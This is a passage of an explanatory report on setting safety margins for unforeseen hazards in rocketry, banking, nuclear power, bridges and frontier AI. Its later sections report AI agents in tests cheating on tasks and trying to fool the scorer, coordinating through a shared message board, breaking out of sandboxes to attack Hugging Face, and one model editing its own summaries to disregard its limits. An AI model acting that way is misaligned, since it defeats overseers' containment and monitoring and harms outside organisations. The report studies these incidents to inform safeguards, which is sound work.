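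Another American programme, PREDICT, searched for the virus that might cause the next pandemic. It ran for ten years from 2009, cost about $200 million and found roughly 1,000 new viruses in animals and people. The virus that causes Covid-19 was not among them. Hulme counts the programme as a failure of early warning, and notes that it closed a few months before the pandemic began. Its supporters can fairly reply that it trained laboratory staff and drew attention to coronaviruses.

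For its 2012 edition, the council commissioned a review of its four earlier reports. The reviewers thought the reports had judged the direction of change better than its speed, and asked for more on crises and sudden breaks. They gave a general assessment and did not count hits and misses. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced that she was closing the group that wrote the reports.

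Singapore set up its Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme in 2004, after police uncovered a terrorist plot and SARS killed 33 people there. Its analysts sort large amounts of text with software that can detect, for example, whether opinion on a subject is turning negative. Other governments have treated the programme as a model, but there appears to be no public assessment of how accurate its warnings have been, so its reputation rests on its methods.

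### Britain looks back in 2026

The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) lists, in a section called "Looking Back", eight incidents or groups of incidents from the previous year that needed a response across government. They include drought, record June temperatures, three winter storms, terrorist attacks in Manchester and Golders Green, a meningitis outbreak in Kent and an outbreak of hantavirus on the ship MV *Hondius*.

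The list is useful, but officials did not compare it with their earlier assessments. Heatwaves, storms and terrorist attacks have long been on the national register, so most of these incidents would probably count as hits. The hantavirus outbreak is less clear, because it depends on whether a general entry for infectious disease is enough or the entry had to describe an outbreak at sea that would require officials to bring home more than 20 people. The Cabinet Office also left out threats it had rated as likely that did not occur, so nobody can count the false alarms.

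Officials could score the register without much extra work, because they already give each risk a range of likelihood. If 20 risks each have a 5% to 25% chance of happening within five years, between one and five of them should happen. If none or ten did, the estimates would need correcting. Officials could also count the emergencies that matched no entry.

### Why the record is hard to read

Vague wording lets the same event count as a hit or a miss. Hulme lists Covid-19 among major events that were not widely anticipated, alongside the financial crisis of 2008 and the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Yet the 2008 *Global Trends* report described something very like Covid-19. Hulme also mentions a scan of future problems in the study of invasive species that named military conflict as an issue, but not in Europe. Whether the war in Ukraine counts as a hit for that scan depends on how strict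 the judge is.

People also remember the warnings that came true. Suppose an agency publishes 100 loosely worded warnings, each with a 5% chance of matching some event within ten years by luck. About five will match, and there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will. Anyone who searches the archive after a disaster will probably find a sentence that seems to predict it, even if the agency has no skill at forecasting.

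A simple score of past warnings might count a successful one as a false alarm, because the threat it named was averted. For example, the 2016 conservation scan raised the danger of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. Countries then agreed to restrict it, which partly averted the threat, according to Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025). The same scan named the rise of artificial superintelligence. Sutherland and colleagues now identify this as an issue that has developed rapidly, though they do not claim that anyone has built a superintelligence.

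*Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* points out that medical horizon scanning also has no standard guidance on reporting how scanners find, select and rank topics. This makes it hard to tell whether one scan did better than another or just used easier criteria. A scan would be much easier to judge if its organisers wrote down what would count as a hit, the deadline and the probability they gave it, and later asked outsiders to count the misses.

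### From naming threats to allowing for unnamed ones

Naming a threat lets people take specific measures, such as training beekeepers to recognise a hornet, but it does not directly help with threats that are not on the list. Hulme suggests that each panel member propose at least one very unlikely event, known as a wild card, which would lengthen the list but would still be a named threat.

A government can prepare for unnamed threats by testing its general ability to respond. In 2026, for the first time, the British government had a dedicated team challenge its assessment of 23 response capabilities. But it still measures those capabilities against planning assumptions drawn from listed risks.

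An agency can use a scored miss rate to help decide how large its general allowance should be. In the 2013 species scan, 31 of the listed species arrived and between 24 and 46 species were missed, a ratio of 0.8 to 1.5 missed species for each listed one that arrived. Suppose an agency expects the listed species to cost it £10 million a year. If missed species do as much harm on average as listed ones, it should set aside another £8 million to £15 million for them. If they do half as much, it needs another £4 million to £7 million. This method is like the margin ratio for spacecraft, but it uses a count of surprises instead of a reconstruction of past risk.

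An agency can use the same count to decide how many people to keep available. Between 24 and 46 missed species in ten years is roughly two to five a year. If each one occupies a response team for four months, the work would take 10 to 18 team-months a year, so the agency needs one or two teams that aren't assigned to particular species in advance.

An allowance based on the number of past misses works only if the surprises are of broadly similar size. One estimate puts the cost of invasive species to the British economy at about £3.9 billion a year, most of it from one fungus, which causes ash dieback. An allowance that covered the usual surprises could be hundreds of times too small for that one. The disease was already in Britain by 2013, but the scan would not have caught a fungus like it, because the experts looked only at plants, animals and seaweeds.

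## Using failures to set the size of a margin

An agency that counts the threats it missed can correct its next allowance. Many trades do this less formally, by changing their rules after each disaster. This suggests that margins end up about the right size only where people keep correcting them after failures. If so, an allowance in a field without failures is largely a guess, however carefully calculated.

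When something fails, investigators find the cause, engineers or regulators change the design or the rule, and the change resets the margin. After a Boeing 707 lost half its tailplane near Lusaka in 1977, for example, investigators found a hidden fatigue crack. The next year American regulators began requiring makers of new airliners to calculate how fast cracks would grow and to plan inspections that would find them in time. The safety factor stayed at 1.5 because the accident had exposed a lack of inspection rather than of strength.

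### How quickly rockets improve

Engineers call this kind of improvement reliability growth. *Methodology for Evaluating Reliability Growth Programs of Discrete Systems* (Hall, 2008) defines it as removing a design's weaknesses by finding out how prototypes fail, analysing the causes and correcting them.

Benjamin and colleagues estimated its pace for the Molniya and Soyuz family, Atlas, Delta and the Space Shuttle. In each case the probability of loss on flight n fell roughly as

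P(n) = P(0) × exp(−0.018n)

The risk halves after about 40 flights, when 0.018n reaches 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. A rocket that starts with a 1 in 3 chance of failure would have about a 1 in 6 chance after 40 flights, 1 in 13 after 80 and 1 in 26 after 120.

The four curves start at between 13% and 72% but fall at the same rate. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this to a policy, shared by all the programmes, of removing each cause of failure as soon as it was found. A simple model gives the same result. Suppose a rocket has many hidden flaws, each with a 1 in 56 chance of causing a failure on any flight, and engineers fix each flaw after it causes one. The number of flaws determines the starting risk, but the share of that risk remaining after n flights is about exp(−n/56), which matches the fitted curve. Learning from failures removes common flaws like these quickly but leaves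 rare ones almost untouched. If each flaw had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure instead, halving the risk would take about 6,900 flights.

The four curves fit the Shuttle's record only roughly. Even the lowest implies about six losses in 120 flights, but the Shuttle had only two in 135. The curves are better evidence of how fast the risk fell than of its actual level.

The engineer James Duane described a slower kind of improvement in 1964, using data on aircraft and electrical power equipment. In his model, the failure rate falls as a power of total operating time. With an exponent of 0.5, which is typical of a vigorous improvement programme, operating time must quadruple to halve the failure rate. The twelvefold fall in Duane's data would then require 144 times the early operating time, and the sixfold fall in the US Army's data 36 times. If rockets follow Duane's model after their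 first hundred flights or so, each halving of their risk will take more flights than the last, rather than a constant 40.

Design changes can also undo some of the improvement. *Reliability growth and the caveats of averaging* examined Centaur, an upper stage that has flown on several American rockets. Its average success rate understated the risk of the first launches almost tenfold and overstated that of the last ones more than threefold. But several failures came from changes engineers made to improve the stage or fit it to a new rocket. The US National Academies warn that a change in test conditions can also lower reliability. For example, a system that engineers have tested and corrected in the cold may become less reliable when they first test it in the heat, even though it has fewer flaws than before.

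New rockets have failed on early flights far more often than probabilistic risk assessments predicted, according to NASA's *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*. *Launch vehicle reliability growth* (Mattenberger, Leszczynski and colleagues, 2012) warns that assessing only the mature state of a rocket that will fly rarely can be "dangerously misleading". At two flights a year, halving the early risk would take about 20 years.

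### Counting bad days at banks

Bank supervisors have partly automated the link between failures and margins. A bank's trading model forecasts its value-at-risk, the loss it should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. Each day with a larger loss counts as an exception, so an accurate model produces an average of 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets a multiplier for the bank's modelled market risk according to the number of exceptions in the past year.

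| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

If the modelled figure is £100 million, the fifth exception raises the capital requirement from £150 million to £170 million. The bank has to explain every exception, but the supervisor can require more capital without first finding the fault. In the red zone, the supervisor may also stop the bank from using the model.

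The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains the size of the steps. A model with five exceptions in 250 days appears to cover 98% of days instead of 99%. On a bell curve, the loss at the 99% level is 1.13 times the loss at the 98% level, and multiplying 1.50 by 1.13 gives 1.70. A model with ten exceptions appears to cover 96% of days, and the same calculation gives 1.99. The Committee says it also considered the risk of losses more extreme than a bell curve allows, but the steps are so close to the bell-curve figures that they include little extra for such losses.

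A year of results is weak evidence about a model. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more exceptions, which would raise the bank's capital requirement unnecessarily. A model that covers only 98% of days, and so has twice as many exceptions as it should, has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. The Committee made the requirement rise in several steps because no single cut-off would keep both errors rare.

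The test also counts bad days without measuring how large the losses were. A loss slightly above the forecast and one ten times as large each count as one exception, though only the larger loss might bankrupt the bank.

Supervisors can also suspend the link between exceptions and multipliers. When markets fell in March 2020 and exceptions multiplied, British and euro-area supervisors let banks offset the increase in their multipliers. EU banks remain under older rules until January 2027, with multipliers from 3 to 4 on a different measure of risk, as A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation delaying application date* explains. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts delegated regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026) reports that the EU will then temporarily relax some of the new tests of banks' models. The European Commission wanted to protect EU banks from a disadvantage while other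 countries delayed their rules, and the models' performance had little to do with its decision.

### What a clean record can show

Where failures are rare, people often point to a record of success instead. If each independent trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure probability that the record cannot rule out with 95% confidence. For small p, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

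| Trials without a failure | Highest risk still consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A rocket that flew every week would take 577 years to complete 30,000 flights. A single failure in that time would raise the number required to about 47,000.

Before Challenger's last flight, NASA had flown the Shuttle safely 24 times. That record ruled out only risks above about 1 in 9 per flight, so it was consistent with both the hindsight estimate of 1 in 12 and the most optimistic early estimate of 1 in 10,000.

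The formula also assumes that every trial exposes the system to the same danger. All 24 of those flights took off in warmer weather than Challenger's last one, so they were poor tests of whether the O-ring seals would work in the cold, and even many more warm-weather launches would not have helped much.

### How success erodes a margin

Every day, managers see the weight, expense or delay that a margin adds, but they learn that it is too small only when something fails. A long run of success therefore gives them reasons to cut the margin and none to increase it.

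Hot gas was not supposed to damage the seals in the Space Shuttle's boosters, but engineers found erosion after several early flights. On one flight it reached a third of the way into a seal's radius. Tests suggested that a seal would hold until the erosion was three times as deep, so NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, objected that the design had allowed for no erosion. He argued that a bridge does not have a safety factor of three if a beam cracks a third of the way through under a load that should not damage it.

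Benjamin and colleagues cite the management researchers William Starbuck and Frances Milliken, who argued that 24 successful flights made NASA confident enough to begin "fine-tuning" the Shuttle until it broke. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the gradual acceptance of damage the normalisation of deviance. It happened again when a piece of foam from the fuel tank struck a booster two missions before Columbia's last flight, and NASA kept flying.

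Bridge designers cut their margins over several decades. As they learned that the weight of a long suspension bridge's cables and deck helped to steady it, they made these bridges slimmer. Each bridge that stood encouraged them to make the next one slimmer.

| Bridge | Opened | Main span | Depth of deck structure | Depth to span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williamsburg, New York | 1903 | 1,600 ft | 40 ft | 1:40 |
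| Golden Gate, San Francisco | 1937 | 4,200 ft | 25 ft | 1:168 |
| Bronx-Whitestone, New York | 1939 | 2,300 ft | 11 ft | 1:209 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 2,800 ft | 8 ft | 1:350 |

The replacement bridge at Tacoma had trusses 33 feet deep, a depth-to-span ratio of 1:85. After one failure, engineers had reversed much of the previous four decades' move toward slimmer decks.

Cutting a margin is sometimes right, because an unnecessary one wastes money that could reduce some other risk. Cuts are safest when engineers have measured how much of the margin normal conditions use up. The earlier bridges had shown that slim decks could carry traffic and withstand a steady wind, but not that they would resist twisting. After 1940 engineers routinely tested models of long bridges in wind tunnels, where they could find that weakness without losing a bridge.

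### Learning from near misses

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Instrument readings misled the operators, who cut off emergency cooling water but understood the problem within about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but it had not done so by March 1979, when a very similar sequence of events melted part of the core at Three Mile Island.

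The NRC now searches for such warnings systematically. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes how analysts review the reports that plants must file after certain faults and shutdowns. If an event disrupted the plant, they calculate the chance, given what went wrong, that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and the core would have been damaged. If equipment was broken but nothing else happened, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

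Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply. It has two diesel generators, each with an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the crew has a 1 in 10 chance of failing to restore power in time. The chance of core damage is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000. If one generator was already broken, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor when the chance of core damage is at least 1 in a million, as important at 1 in 10,000 and as significant at 1 in 1,000. The broken generator turns an ordinary precursor into a significant one, although the public would see the same harmless shutdown in both cases.

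*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten accident precursors for 2024. Plants filed 165 reports. Analysts screened out 141, examined the other 24 and found nine of the precursors. Inspectors identified the tenth, a generator failure at a plant in Louisiana. The plant had filed no report on it, so a regulator that relied only on reports would have missed one of the ten precursors.

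American plants had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. But two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, those two each carried about 67 times as much risk as one of the others, so the number of near misses is a poor guide to danger unless analysts weight them by severity.

The regulator can also use the programme to find a weakening safeguard before an accident happens. Diesel generator failures led to 16 precursors in the latest three years, matching the highest total for any three-year period. Hunter found no statistically significant trend over the decade, but the regulator can examine how plants maintain their generators without waiting for one.

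Precursor analysis is weaker against unknown hazards because it uses the same kind of risk model that might have omitted the hazard. If an event reveals a new route to an accident, the model may give it no probability until somebody adds it. Hunter reports that no new ways for components to fail emerged during the decade. That is reassuring about familiar equipment, but less so about routes that the analysts would not have recognised.

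Even so, attaching a probability of failure to a near miss makes it harder to mistake for a success. NASA's managers could treat a damaged seal as proof that the design tolerated damage. An estimate of how likely the seal was to fail next time would have made that view much harder to defend.

### When the loop works

Whether failures can correct a margin depends on several conditions.

| Condition | Where it holds | Where it fails |
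|---|---|---|
| Survivors can still correct the margin | A bank has five slightly larger losses than its model forecast | One loss bankrupts the bank |
| Failures are frequent | Early rockets | Core melts at nuclear plants |
| Investigators can find the cause | Airliners with flight recorders | A disease that follows decades of exposure to many products |
| Others learn of the failure | The NRC's published precursors | The warning from Davis-Besse |
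| The next system resembles the last | Delta, which engineers developed from Thor | A bridge much slimmer than any before it |

NASA's cost overruns show that these conditions are not enough. The overruns are survivable, common, public and well explained, yet the study of 34 missions found no improvement in reserves over 20 years. A low estimate helps a project win approval, and taxpayers pay most of the overrun. The person who sets a margin must therefore also suffer if it is too small, or answer to somebody who does.

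Asbestos insurers suffered losses, but their estimates stayed too low for decades because courts and claimants kept changing what insurers had to pay for. Fast-changing technologies pose a similar problem, so the AI incidents of 2026 provide only limited evidence about later models.

Failures often improve a margin, but they do not reliably bring it to the right size. A field that has never had a failure can also have a large enough margin, because its designers were cautious or lucky. But nobody can tell from its record whether the margin is barely adequate or ten times larger than necessary.

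When a whole system cannot be allowed to fail, engineers can still test its parts until they fail. If each of America's 95 or so reactors tested two diesel generators every month, the industry would complete 30,000 tests in about 13 years. If no generator failed and the tests resembled a real emergency, that would be enough to show that a generator fails to start no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The tests would not show whether a flood could disable both of a reactor's generators at once.

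## What AI developers and regulators now allow for unforeseen hazards

Companies that build the most advanced AI have no past catastrophes to help them adjust a safety margin, so most of them plan for a few named dangers. Their safety frameworks describe how capable a model would have to be to cause each danger, and commit the company to certain safeguards at that point. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI.

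### From a named danger to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a typical example, tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, called High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI aims to prevent severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

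OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets several conditions, one of which is that it is measurable. That condition alone excludes unknown hazards, because nobody can design a test for a danger they have not thought of. In the first version of its framework, in December 2023, OpenAI did promise to keep searching for new categories of catastrophic risk, but this is a form of horizon scanning and has the same limits.

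OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy, among other rules, California's 2025 act on frontier AI, which defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk. A developer can therefore probably comply with the act without making any allowance for hazards that nobody foresaw.

### When tests cannot rule a danger out

One clear allowance is that developers may treat a model as above a threshold if tests cannot show that it is below.

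| Date | Model | OpenAI's precautionary classification |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High for biological and chemical weapons |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High for cyber-attacks |
| August 2026 | Astra | Possibly Critical for cyber-attacks |

OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, and confirmed the classification on 1 September. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that many Astra training and testing jobs stayed on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. The company also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools. Monitoring its advanced models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored work.

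Adding safeguards when tests are inconclusive can be worth the cost even if the model is probably harmless. Suppose tests leave a 20% chance that a model is past a threshold and, if it is, releasing it without safeguards carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $500 billion loss. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.001 × $500 billion, or $100 million, so safeguards that would prevent the loss are worth up to that much. But an unlisted hazard has no threshold and no test, so it can't produce the inconclusive result that triggers this precaution.

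### Anthropic's buffer

Anthropic's first policy contained something closer to an engineer's safety factor. It measured training in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in method. Its tests were meant to give a warning while a model still had about a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one. Staff had to repeat the tests each time effective compute grew fourfold.

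If the warning comes at 100 units of compute and the danger at 600, a model that passes a test at 99 units fails its next one at 396. While staff finished that test, training could grow by another half and still be below 600. The buffer allowed for slow or infrequent testing, and for some error about where the danger began. It gave no protection if a new training method added a dangerous skill without much extra compute, or if nobody was testing for the danger.

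Anthropic also relied on the buffer in case a released model proved more capable than its tests had suggested. According to a passage of the old policy quoted in a discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the buffer meant that the company should not usually have to withdraw such a model. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic relied more on judgement, asking staff to forecast how far a model might improve before the next round of tests.

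Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a rewrite from February 2026, dismantled the structure that had included the buffer. It has no chapter on capability assessment and now covers the company's safety levels in an appendix. Anthropic instead publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of planned safety work. Since April, the trust that oversees the company has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports. An outside reviewer may notice a hazard missing from the reports, which a fixed buffer could not reveal, but the reviewer's opinion is easier to dispute than a ratio of six to one.

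Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it would not honor, but feared that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### The EU code's safety margin

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than any developer's framework to the margins used in other fields. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to meet their duties under the AI Act.

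The code requires developers to assess four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), each developer must also compile its own list of other risks from broad types of harm, including harm to public health, public security and fundamental rights. This adds risks and tailors the assessment to the model, but the developer still has to think of each additional risk.

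For every risk on its list, the developer sets an acceptable level and keeps a safety margin below it. The margin has to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. It should also reflect how accurate similar past assessments have been. Benjamin and colleagues used the same kind of evidence for spacecraft. However, the code suggests no number for the margin, and developers have hardly begun to record how accurate their assessments are.

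The weakness is that the safety margin applies separately to each identified risk. CSET describes the process as ending when a model is acceptable across all identified risks. Suppose a developer will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster from each of five listed risks, and keeps its calculated figure for each below 1 in 3,000. Each risk then stays within the limit even if the developer's figure is too low by a factor of three. A sixth risk that nobody listed has no limit and no margin, even if it is larger than the other five combined.

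### The agents that left their test

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws when their agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. But the sandboxes could reach an internal store of software packages, and that store could reach the internet.

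Agents used the store to leave each other messages and to send requests outside. About 1,200 of them used the message board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of three investigators from the testing organisation METR and the research group Redwood. The agents worked out a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. OpenAI found that many agents carried on because they expected the scorer to check their method as well as their answer. The scorer did not check their method, so they gained nothing by breaking into Hugging Face.

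Several of OpenAI's assumptions failed at once.

| Assumption | What happened | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The sandboxes were isolated | All of them depended on one software store, which had unknown flaws | One compromised service must not be enough to reach the internet |
| Agents on separate tasks would not cooperate | They shared discoveries and divided up the work | New training to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources |
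| Monitoring could concentrate on the riskiest work | Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning in these tests | Compulsory for the training and testing of advanced models with tools |
| Staff would pass on early warnings | One team saw messages and internet access in late May, but those who handled a related outage in July did not grasp their significance | Clearer rules on whom to tell, and a pause if nobody can dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes |

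Little of this was strictly unknown. Researchers have watched AI systems cheat at their tasks for a decade, and OpenAI was already monitoring agents' reasoning in other work. It later estimated that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The surprise was how the agents got out. If each of 1,200 agents has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, there is a 70% chance that at least one will, and it can share the discovery with all the others through a message board. Assessing one agent at a time would miss most of that danger. The shared store also caused every sandbox to fail at once, much as fragments from one engine cut all three of the DC-10's hydraulic systems.

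AI models have also behaved unexpectedly in other cases. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its standard tests had not captured. OpenAI later published six more cases. In one, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, an unreleased model edited the summaries it used to continue its own work so that it would disregard its normal limits, and OpenAI found 27 instances.

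OpenAI warns, "Future incidents may not resemble this one." Ajeya Cotra, another of the three investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. Near misses help correct a margin only if the next failure is also small enough to survive.

### Cutting the connection

Despite the first repairs, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network controls on 20 September and reached the internet. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

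In October OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access, on simulated sites and stored copies of web pages. Anthropic had begun restricting access two weeks earlier, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reported. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that full isolation would be worth the trouble for a company acting alone, because research teams would in effect have to move into the data centres.

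This rule allows for unknown hazards better than most of the earlier ones, because it limits what an agent can damage, whatever its reason. OpenAI has also built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of someone giving the order. In July, eight days passed between the break-in at Hugging Face and the alert that led to its discovery, so noticing a problem may matter more than stopping it quickly.

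Isolation is the most general safeguard, but it ends when people start to use the model, which is when the model can affect the most people. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company relies on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and increasingly on the model's own good behaviour as the model gains wider access.

Three American agencies took a similar approach in October, when they issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in AI training and testing (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The practices include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down and confirming that agents are contained before restarting them. Developers can take these steps without having predicted the incident.

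### Safety cases before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to make this argument before deployment, so missing evidence counts against the developer, whereas a threshold requires the developer to act only when a test suggests danger.

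On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers document safety in this way before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. By November the company said it had introduced safety cases.

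The guidelines require evidence about the model's behaviour, its containment and the monitoring. Developers should use partly trained models to attack their own sandboxes, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Senior staff must approve each training run. Before they do, colleagues write pre-mortems, in which they imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. These resemble the scenario meetings that Lloyd's recommended and share their limit, though an anonymous or junior critic may name a danger that managers would rather omit. The guidelines cover only training, so they don't address hazards that emerge in use.

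One heading in the proposal is "residual risk completeness", which at least raises the question of what the list has left out. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the proposal as far better than current practice, but he worried about "the enumeration pattern" and did not think that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

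### Named risks or a general limit

Developers have good reasons to start from named risks. They can design a test for a specific danger, and a company that publishes its threshold in advance finds it harder to move the threshold later. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get the attention they deserve. Work on a named risk can also protect against others. OpenAI isolated its research systems more tightly partly because Astra was so good at cyber-attacks, and that isolation would also slow an agent causing trouble for any other reason.

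Critics reply that the thresholds can miss a catastrophe even within the listed categories. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a commentary on the first version, said it would be a potentially fatal flaw if a model could cause a catastrophe without reaching Critical in any category. The July attack gives this some support, because it grew out of cheating and cooperation between agents, whereas the cyber threshold measures what a model can do when asked.

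David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and argued that the problem lies deeper than particular rules. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes his call for more attention to culture. NASA's researchers similarly set larger margins when a project puts its schedule ahead of safety. But outsiders can check a threshold much more easily than they can check a culture.

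Independent bodies mostly recommend gathering more evidence and adding more layers of protection. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts, found that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use, and favoured combining several safeguards. METR wants outside investigators to find the root causes of incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that they would need to rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data. Such investigations would improve the incident records that could be used to set safety margins.

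According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed a limit on AI that does not depend on identifying a specific danger. They argue that even a well-behaved system could escape human control if it became much more capable than people can understand. They would cap how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise the cap as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each level.

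Like an insurer's cap on payments, this limits exposure, and it could reduce the danger from hazards that nobody has listed. It depends on measuring general capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (lower is better), alongside other tests. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without appearing to approach the cap. Outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limit.

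## Estimating an allowance for unforeseen catastrophic risk from AI

None of the rules AI developers follow today gives a figure for the risk from hazards missing from their lists. NASA's margin ratio, the missed risk divided by the calculated risk, can provide one. The arithmetic is easy, but the analyst first has to choose which harm to consider, which list of hazards to use, which technologies to compare AI with and what probability to start from. Each choice can make the answer several times larger or smaller.

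### Define the harm, the date and the list

A usable question might be how likely AI is to cause at least 10,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage by the end of 2036 through a route that was not on the analyst's list when it was finalized in October 2026.

The usefulness of evidence depends on the level of harm being estimated. Analysts can learn something from smaller accidents about the risk of a catastrophe short of extinction, but less about the risk of extinction, and nobody could check an extinction estimate afterwards. The period covered also matters, because a 2% risk over ten years becomes about 18% over a century if the yearly risk stays constant.

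The list needs the most care. If it includes "loss of control, by any route", hardly any AI catastrophe can count as unlisted. Loss of control is one of the EU code's four named risks but not one of the three dangers OpenAI tracks, so two analysts who started from these different lists could disagree about whether the same event was listed. Each entry should be specific enough that two people judging independently would agree on whether an event matches it.

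### Choose a margin ratio

Benjamin and colleagues consider a ratio of 4 typical for complex systems with little or no operating history, and reserve their larger ratios for new technology under time pressure. Advanced AI fits that description fairly well. Developers compete to release models whose workings they cannot fully explain. The systems can also be tightly coupled, as when a shared software store linked the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A ratio of 4 is therefore a sensible middle value. The top ratio of 9 is for projects under extreme time pressure that put the schedule well above safety. Developers have paused training several times in 2026, which counts against a ratio that high, although some of those pauses came only after something went wrong. An analyst who thinks each model is a modest revision of the last, as the Delta rocket was of Thor, could argue for a ratio of 1.

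Other records give different ratios. Two of the three reactor core melts had unlisted causes, which implies a ratio of 2 for such causes alone. The British scan for invasive species implies 0.8 to 1.5. NASA's ratios also include listed hazards that analysts underestimated, so they cover slightly more than the risk from unlisted routes.

### Find a probability for the listed hazards

A margin ratio multiplies an estimate of known risk. Benjamin and colleagues allow their ratios only when that estimate comes from a full assessment and agrees with long experience of similar systems. AI does not meet this condition, because there is no long record of similar systems and, according to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025), the field has not produced quantified assessments in proportion to the possible harm.

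They propose a method for making them.

1. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to the outside world and the parts of society it could affect. For each feature, they ask what harm would become possible if that feature alone reached its highest plausible level.
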